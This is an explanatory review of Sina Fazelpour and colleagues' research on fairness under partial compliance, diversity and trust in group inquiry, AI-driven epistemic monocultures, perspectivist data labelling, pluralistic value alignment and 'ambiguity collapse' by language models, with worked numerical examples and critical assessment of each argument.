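*Fair Machine Learning Under Partial Compliance* (Dai, Fazelpour and Lipton, 2021) simulates a labour market with 50 employers to see what happens when only some of them adopt a fairness policy. In each round, 1,250 new applicants arrive, every applicant in the market applies to one employer, and each employer hires 10 people. Applicants leave if they have not found a job after 10 rounds. Scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and group B's average is 0.3 below group A's. The simulation does not specify whether the gap reflects real skill or biased scoring.

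Non-compliant employers hire the 10 highest scorers. Compliant ones follow one of two versions of demographic parity:

- Global parity: group B's share of hires matches its share of all applicants in the market.
- Local parity: group B's share of hires matches its share of the people who applied to that employer.

If group B makes up 25% of the market but 15% of one employer's applicants, global parity requires 25% of that employer's hires to come from group B, and local parity requires 15%.

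Dai and colleagues measured progress by the ratio of group B's hiring rate to group A's, which is about 0.75 when nobody complies and 1 at full parity. When applicants choose employers at random, progress is proportional to compliance, so 40% compliance brings 40% of the benefit. This no longer holds when applicants learn which type of employer is more likely to hire people from their group and adjust where they apply.

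| | Group B is 25% of the market | Group B is 50% of the market |
|---|---|---|
| Global parity | 80% compliance brings about half the benefit | 80% compliance brings no benefit |
| Local parity | Almost no benefit up to 20% compliance, full parity by about 30% | Nearly all the benefit comes between 40% and 50% compliance |

Simple arithmetic accounts for the jumps under local parity. The market has 500 jobs per round. When group B is a quarter of the applicants and no employer complies, a ratio of 0.75 gives it about 100 jobs. Once some employers comply, group B's members soon apply almost only to them, and these employers can fill all their places from group B because that is where their applicants come from. At 20% compliance, ten such employers have 100 places, so group B has about as many jobs as before, but at different employers. Each further compliant employer adds to the total until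 group B reaches its proportional share of 125 jobs. This cannot happen under global parity, because a compliant employer takes only a quarter of its staff from group B, however many of the group's members apply.

Local parity therefore achieves equality in the market by segregating it. At equilibrium, non-compliant employers receive no applications from group B, so they hire none of its members. Global parity leads to milder segregation, with group B's share of hires at non-compliant employers falling sharply as compliance spreads. Both results occur even though nobody in the simulation wants segregation. An employer with a moral reason to comply might well object to this, since people often defend affirmative action as a way of bringing groups together.

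The sorting can also mislead an auditor. Suppose a compliant employer following global parity hires 30 of 150 applicants from group A and 10 of 80 from group B. Its non-compliant rival hires 35 of 175 from group A and 5 of 40 from group B. Both hire 20% of their group A applicants and 12.5% of their group B applicants, so an audit of either company's own applicants gives the same result, although the first hires twice as many from group B. These numbers are invented, but Dai and colleagues found the same pattern at equilibrium. They point out that an audit of Pymetrics, the hiring company that Fazelpour and Lipton had criticised, looked only at its own applicants. An auditor would have to examine the hiring policy itself and compare the company with its competitors.

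Dai and colleagues say they are not predicting what a real labour market would do. Their simulation assumes that applicants know their group's chances at each type of employer, and it leaves out wages and location. Regulators should therefore not use the 80% threshold as a guide, but the reason for the shortfall may apply more widely: applicants respond to a policy, and their response changes what the other employers do.

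### Diverse groups with equal skills

Fazelpour has also used simulations to study how groups reach the truth. Researchers often assume that a demographically diverse group does better only if its members think differently. This assumption could limit diversity efforts to cases where demographic groups have different cognitive styles, according to a post in The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*. Fazelpour and Daniel Steel tested the assumption in *Diversity, Trust, and Conformity* (2022) by simulating two groups with exactly the same abilities.

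Each person in the simulation tries to find the better of two options, like doctors comparing two treatments. One succeeds 50% of the time and the other 50.1%. In every round, each person runs 1,000 trials of the option they currently think is better, and sees their own results and those of the people they are connected to. A person whose estimate starts at α/(α + β) updates it to (α + s)/(α + β + n) after seeing s successes in n trials. The group succeeds if everyone favours the better option after 3,000 rounds. Fazelpour and Steel ran each version 10,000 times.

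In the simulations, people gave results from the other group a weight w between 0 and 1, with lower values representing more distrust. When everyone could see everyone else's results, groups with very little trust (w = 0.005) did worst. But groups with complete trust (w = 1) came second to last, behind those with w = 0.0125 and w = 0.025. Some distrust helped most when the two groups were the same size.

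This happens because an unlucky set of results can make the better option look worse. If everyone believes those results at once, they all switch to the other option and nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Distrust keeps some people testing the better option for longer. In a group of ten split evenly, w = 0.1 overtook complete trust in fewer than 200 rounds. Distrust helped little when each person had only two contacts, because misleading results already spread slowly, and it delayed agreement.

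A second simulation added pressure to conform. It made the difference between the options larger, at 50% and 51%, and people now chose the option with the highest value of

(1 − κ) × (its estimated success rate) + κ × (members of one's own group who chose it last round ÷ everyone in one's network).

Suppose κ, the strength of the wish to conform, is 0.0125, and ten people can all see one another. One correctly believes in the better option, while the other nine choose the worse one. The dissenter expects to gain about 0.0099 by choosing the better option. If all ten belong to the same group, the pressure to conform is 0.0125 × (9/10 − 1/10) = 0.01, just enough to make the dissenter give in. If they are split evenly between two groups, only the other four members of the dissenter's group exert pressure, which falls to 0.0125 × (4/10 − 1/10) = 0.00375. The dissenter then keeps choosing the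 better option, and the others see the results.

At κ = 0.05 the dissenter would give in either way. In the full simulation, mixed groups did better than uniform ones only when the wish to conform was weak, and a single outsider was enough to bring some benefit. When the wish to conform was strong, uniform groups did better, because mixed groups tended to split, with each subgroup settling on a different option.

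Diversity can help even when the groups have the same skills, as long as the problem is hard enough for early mistakes to matter and the friction is mild. Fazelpour and Steel built part of this result into the simulation by assuming that outsiders reduce the pressure to conform. They took that assumption from experiments with people. In one, three members of a fraternity or sorority tried to solve a murder mystery with a newcomer, and they did better when the newcomer came from outside their fraternity or sorority. The simulation adds evidence about what happens when such effects build up over thousands of rounds. Fazelpour and Rubin (2024), in *Diversity and homophily in group inquiry*, give the same reason for combining simulations with experiments, which generally cover small groups over short periods.

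Fazelpour and Steel think a good model should show a benefit from diversity where studies of people find one and no benefit where they do not, rather than give the same result under all conditions. Their model matches the finding that diversity helps more when groups are evenly balanced. It does not reproduce the harm that some studies have found when a few women join a mostly male field, perhaps because everyone in the simulation has equal status and no one can leave. They warn managers against using the result as a reason to stir up distrust among their staff.

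### AI advice and scientific diversity

A shared source of advice can have the same effect as too much trust. *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2025) simulates 100 scientists who use AI. Each scientist's research approach is a string of 20 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to use a certain tool. The value of each choice depends on five others, so a change that helps one scientist may hurt another. Scientists can improve by changing one choice at a time or by copying a more successful colleague.

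The AI can change four of the 20 choices at once. The general version passes on those four choices from one of the most successful scientists. The personalised version tries all 16 combinations and recommends the best one for the scientist who asked. O'Brien and colleagues tested the AI as an "Oracle", which summarises existing research and replaces some learning from colleagues, and as a "Quant", which analyses data and replaces some independent exploration.

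General advice from the Oracle brought quick gains, but the scientists' approaches soon became alike and they settled on a worse solution. Personalised advice from the Oracle gave the best results when scientists had a 25% chance of consulting the AI at each opportunity. At 75%, scientists who received personalised advice also got stuck, and the community that did best was one where only half the scientists had access to the AI. General advice from the Quant always did worst. At the 25% rate, personalised advice from the Quant did best, but giving it to half the scientists worked almost as well.

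The simulation models personalisation unusually favourably, because its AI knows exactly how good each of the 16 combinations would be for the scientist's project. A real system that adapts to what a user already believes or likes to hear could have a quite different effect. The simulated AI also always works on the same four choices and never gets better at the task, so the simulation cannot show how much scientists should use any actual system. The result about general advice has more support. A follow-up paper by Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, found that giving everyone the same guidance helped only under a narrow combination of conditions, which included the structure of the problem and how capable the scientists were without AI.

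## Diversity and disagreement in AI design and value alignment

In the simulations, diversity means only that a community contains two groups. But a company that wants a "diverse" team or dataset has to decide what the word means. In *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (2021), Fazelpour and De-Arteaga complain that AI researchers use it for several things. They distinguish three concepts of diversity, using a classification that Daniel Steel, Fazelpour and others published in 2018.

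- Egalitarian diversity: a group is diverse if its subgroups are about the same size.
- Representative diversity: a group is diverse if its make-up matches a reference population, such as a country's residents or the people qualified for a job.
- Normic diversity: a group is diverse if its members differ from the socially dominant category, or if it leans towards people whom institutions have historically excluded.

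Their example is a population in which 40% of people belong to the dominant group A and 20% each to B, C and D. Institutions have long excluded D. Two panels have the following members:

| | Population | Mostly-A panel | Mostly-D panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A / B / C / D | 40 / 20 / 20 / 20% | 60 / 20 / 20 / 0% | 0 / 20 / 20 / 60% |
| Simpson's index | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Distance from population | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
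| Members outside A | 60% | 40% | 100% |

Simpson's index, an egalitarian measure, is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares. It equals 1 − (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.56 for both panels because it ignores which group is largest. The distance is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the panel's shares and the population's. By this measure the mostly-A panel is more representative, although the mostly-D panel is more diverse in the normic sense. The 2021 preprint suggests that the mostly-D panel might also be more representative. This looks like a slip, but the argument for a separate normic concept does not depend on it.

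The case for egalitarian diversity rests on an ideal of equal participation, and the case for representative diversity on an ideal of representative democracy. Representative diversity can also inform people better. If 95% of experts accept a well-supported finding, a panel split evenly between believers and doubters would mislead people. Normic diversity is about justice. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga argue that a public panel on crime-prediction software may need a larger share of Black, Latinx and Indigenous members than the US population has, because the criminal justice system has harmed these communities disproportionately.

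Confusing the concepts of diversity can suggest conflicts with fairness that don't exist. If an ethnic group makes up 2% of a population, a representative dataset of 10,000 people has only 200 of its members, and a model trained on it may serve them badly. Fairness here conflicts only with representative diversity, which the developer may have no good reason to want in a training set.

### How diversity can help a team

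Fazelpour and De-Arteaga describe two ways in which a socially diverse team can perform better. One is that its members may know different things. A team designing a tool to advise students on their courses could include experienced counsellors, who know that part of the job is reassuring anxious students, which a prediction cannot do. The team benefits in this way only if differences in social background come with differences in relevant knowledge, and if the task is open enough for members to use what they know.

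A mixed team may also exchange information better, even if its members know the same things. People who look alike tend to assume they think alike, so they leave things unsaid. They also feel more pressure to agree, and they check each other's claims less carefully. A mixed group can weaken all three tendencies, but only if its members interact and the institution lets them speak freely. Even when a mixed group finds more correct solutions, its members may feel less comfortable and less certain. Over years, that discomfort may lead a dominant group to keep newcomers out, which would eliminate the benefit.

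Reviews of many studies report that diversity's overall effect on performance ranges from positive to slightly negative. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga conclude that adding a few people from an underrepresented group and waiting for results may set those people up to fail. They also reject the "business case" for diversity because it makes people from marginalised groups justify their presence by raising performance.

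Bo Cowgill and colleagues asked engineers to write software that predicted people's maths performance and found no evidence that women or minority engineers produced less biased code. Biased training data caused most of the bias. The result seems to weaken the case for diverse design teams. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga reply that the engineers worked alone on a problem that the experimenters had already defined, so neither route had much chance to work. The reply is fair, but it isn't evidence that diverse teams build better systems. A better test would let mixed and uniform teams choose what to predict and which data to use, and then compare the results.

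### Disagreement that disappears during development

To detect hate speech, a platform usually pays people to label posts and trains a model on the labels. The labellers often disagree. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the long-standing habit of treating such disagreement as a problem with newer "perspectivist" methods, which treat it as information. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) applies the perspectivist idea to the whole process of building an AI system.

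Suppose ten people label two posts, and eight of them see nothing hateful in either. The other two object to both posts, having misread a joke in the first and recognised a coded slur in the second that the other eight don't know. A majority vote marks both posts as harmless. Recording the 8–2 split would preserve more information, but because the split is the same for both posts, we would need the dissenters' reasons to distinguish them.

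Fazelpour and Fleisher warn of what they call perspectival homogenization, the unjustified suppression of relevant disagreement during an AI system's development. It differs from "algorithmic monoculture", in which many firms use the same model and so make the same mistakes. Ten platforms could each build their own model and still discard the dissenting labels, while a single model that everyone uses could come from developers who took dissent seriously.

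They regard homogenization as a risk of the process, so a model's outputs alone are not enough to detect it. Two teams might end up with the same rule on slurs, one after hearing the objections and the other after deleting them. Only the first team has grounds for confidence in the rule, and it will find the rule easier to revise if the objectors turn out to be right. The concern is limited to "unjustified" homogenization, so a platform may still discard labels from someone who clicked at random.

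### What a platform should do differently

Fazelpour and Fleisher base their recommendations on research into how disagreement helps groups learn. It helps partly because people in different social positions have different evidence. Spanish insults vary between countries, so a Chilean may miss one that a Mexican notices. This gives platforms a reason to recruit widely. Developers often look for informative disagreement only in "subjective" tasks, such as judging offensiveness, but Fazelpour and Fleisher think they should look in other tasks too. Doctors, for example, disagree about scans even though the patient either has the disease or doesn't.

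Another reason comes from standpoint theory, a tradition in feminist philosophy. A standpoint is the knowledge and concepts that people gain by collectively examining and resisting a form of oppression. Standpoint theorists often hold that marginalised standpoints give people an advantage in understanding some subjects, such as how an institution excludes them. They treat this as a claim to test in each context and don't assume it holds for every member of a group. A platform that fills a quota of Black labellers for hate speech may therefore still lack the relevant standpoint. It would do better to recruit some people who have documented or campaigned against racist abuse, though Fazelpour and De-Arteaga warn that this work can be especially hard on the mental health of people whom hate speech targets.

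Criticism also reveals assumptions that a group did not know it was making. A labeller who thinks "hateful" means "contains an insult" may never notice this while working alone. Fazelpour and Fleisher therefore want participants to interact and give reasons for their labels. But a mild wish to conform can silence a lone dissenter in a discussion, as Fazelpour and Steel's simulation showed. Labellers could record their judgements privately before they talk, so that the platform can see whether they changed their minds or merely gave in.

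Finally, disagreement keeps a group from settling too early on a mistaken view. Later developers lose that benefit if the dataset they receive shows no sign of dispute. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend documenting dissent so that others can reopen the question. Similarly, when a court publishes a dissenting opinion, the majority still decides the case, but later judges can see the objection.

### What this asks of value alignment

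Value alignment means deciding which human values an AI system should follow and making it follow them. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first is trained to give answers that the second scores highly. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) cites evidence that optimising for a single score tends to make answers more uniform.

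Pluralistic alignment is meant to prevent this by reflecting many people's values and views. Its three main forms would handle a question such as "Is it wrong to eat meat?" differently.

- An Overton-pluralist model sets out the whole range of reasonable answers.
- A steerable model answers from a particular perspective, such as that of a Buddhist or a utilitarian, when a user asks it to.
- A distributionally pluralist model gives each answer about as often as people in some population would.

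Distributional pluralism is close to representative diversity and has the same limits. If 3% of the population recognises a coded slur, a model that matches the population will miss it 97% of the time. An Overton-pluralist model could mention the minority's reading, but only if its developers knew of that reading and thought it reasonable. Fazelpour and Fleisher's argument therefore implies that pluralistic alignment requires more than varied answers: developers must also let people challenge one another's judgements, and record their reasons, before deciding how the model should behave.

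This is why Fazelpour and Fleisher criticise methods that look for consensus. Polis, an online tool for public consultation, lets participants submit statements and vote on other people's. In 2023, Anthropic used it in a project called Collective Constitutional AI to draft rules for a language model from the votes of about 1,000 Americans. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* explains that Polis highlights statements that win support across groups, so divisive ones get less attention. For example, almost everyone may agree that a model should be respectful. A demand that it stop treating a minority's dialect as rude might win 90% support in that minority but 30% elsewhere, and so be left out, although it is much more informative than the general call for respect.

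A defender of consensus could reply that a company has to choose some rules, and that people have more reason to accept rules with support from every side. This is a good argument for using consensus to choose the rules, but a weaker one for using it to decide what the developers hear about. A company could adopt the statements with broad support and still publish the contested ones, with the reasons behind them and why it did not adopt them.

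Fazelpour's public comments on AI risk are mostly about who bears it. In an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, he said that AI's risks are not fairly distributed and can worsen injustice towards people who are already vulnerable. If the misuse of a tool would mainly hurt such people, he thinks an institution should change how it works or, if it cannot, not use the tool. He did not discuss catastrophic risk in the interview. Fazelpour and Fleisher mention red-teaming for biosecurity, in which testers try to get a model to give dangerous biological help, but neither this nor the interview shows how large he thinks the risk of catastrophe is.

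### When a model settles what a word means

Developers can also lose disagreement by giving a model a vague rule to apply. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) examines what happens when a large language model (LLM) picks one of several legitimate interpretations of a term, bypassing the people who would normally argue about it. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to find library books that depicted "sex acts", after a new law prohibited such books. A yes-or-no answer hides the fact that the Bible is a borderline case.

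People settle ambiguities all the time, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to do so to be useful. They think models deserve special attention because models settle ambiguities easily and on a huge scale, users tend to treat the result as final, and there is usually no procedure for appeal. They sort the possible harms into three levels.

At the level of process, people lose a chance to think and to help decide what a term means. At the level of output, the user may receive somebody else's value judgement as fact. For example, a manager who asks which applicant is most "qualified" may get a name without learning that the model favoured individual productivity over leadership. At the level of society, one reading can become the default. Fixing a single meaning can also break up a coalition. The slogan "we are the 99%" united people with different grievances partly because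 nobody had to spell out what it meant.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues' main alignment example is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles. These principles have to use broad words such as "harmful" to cover many situations. When He and colleagues had several models apply Anthropic's principles to the same scenarios, the models' judgments of what benefited humanity differed in 85% of the scenarios. He and colleagues saw this as inconsistency to be reduced through tighter rules or a uniform way of reading them, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues see it as a sign that the principle leaves a real moral choice to the model. They add that complete agreement could be worse, because it would make one defensible reading look like the only one.

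The figure supports this less well than they suggest. Models can give different answers because of differences in training or sensitivity to wording, even where informed people would agree. And if agreement and disagreement between models are both signs of a problem, neither can show how big the problem is. To find out, researchers would have to ask people to judge the same scenarios and explain their answers.

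Another of their examples is closer to Fazelpour's work on fairness. Researchers found that models asked for "unbiased" answers consistently ignored differences between social groups, although some reasonable ideas of fairness require attention to those differences. The models were applying the race-blind ideal that Anderson criticised, though nobody had chosen it.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that models could offer several interpretations or ask what the user means. They also describe a moderation system that checks a post against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the post goes to human policymakers, who can clarify the rule. This would catch some borderline cases but miss those where the model gives the same questionable verdict every time.

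### Costs, relevance and whose values prevail

Collecting reasons from labellers is expensive. If five people label each of 100,000 posts and each label takes ten seconds, the work takes about 1,390 hours. Asking for a one-minute explanation of every label would add about 8,330 hours, while asking only about the 10% of posts on which labellers disagree would add about 830. A large company could afford the second option, but it would miss a slur that none of the five recognised, so a platform would also need specialists to check some of the posts on which everyone agreed.

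It is harder to say who should decide which disagreement is relevant. A company can dismiss inconvenient objections as noise if it decides, but if every objection counts, a group that wants to protect its own abuse of others can demand a place among the labellers. Fazelpour and Fleisher's reasons help a little, because they focus on what a dissenter knows and whether others have answered the objection. But applying that test takes judgement, and the company has an interest in the result. Outside reviewers with access to the recorded dissent would be a useful check.

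Some readers will doubt standpoint theory, especially the claim that marginalised people can have an advantage in knowledge. Fazelpour and Fleisher reply that their case needs only the weaker premises that people in different situations sometimes notice different things and that criticism sometimes exposes mistakes. This seems right for most of the recommendations. But the advice to seek out standpoints, beyond recruiting people from many backgrounds, requires evidence for a stronger claim, that people who have worked against a form of oppression recognise things that others in the same group miss. A platform could test this by comparing the two groups' labels and reasons.

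Better-informed people may still disagree about values. Two people can understand a slur's history and harm, yet disagree about whether a platform should remove a novel that quotes it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes the question of whose values to align with as important and unaddressed. In an article that MINT's *Paper in AI & Society (2025)* summarises, Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that when reasonable people disagree morally, crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI do not give a model's controversial answers enough justification or political legitimacy. Fazelpour and Fleisher's proposals could improve the justification, since developers would have heard the best objections. But legitimacy also depends on having the authority to decide, which a well-informed company may lack.

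LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats alignment as a question of governance for similar reasons. He asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what drawbacks. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga say they have "no context-free solution" to conflicts between values, but they suggest that people who disagree about values may still agree on an action, as when one person wants a warning label on the novel to protect readers and another wants one to prevent a ban. They also suggest that conflicts between values, like those between fairness metrics, may ease over time if institutions change the conditions behind them.
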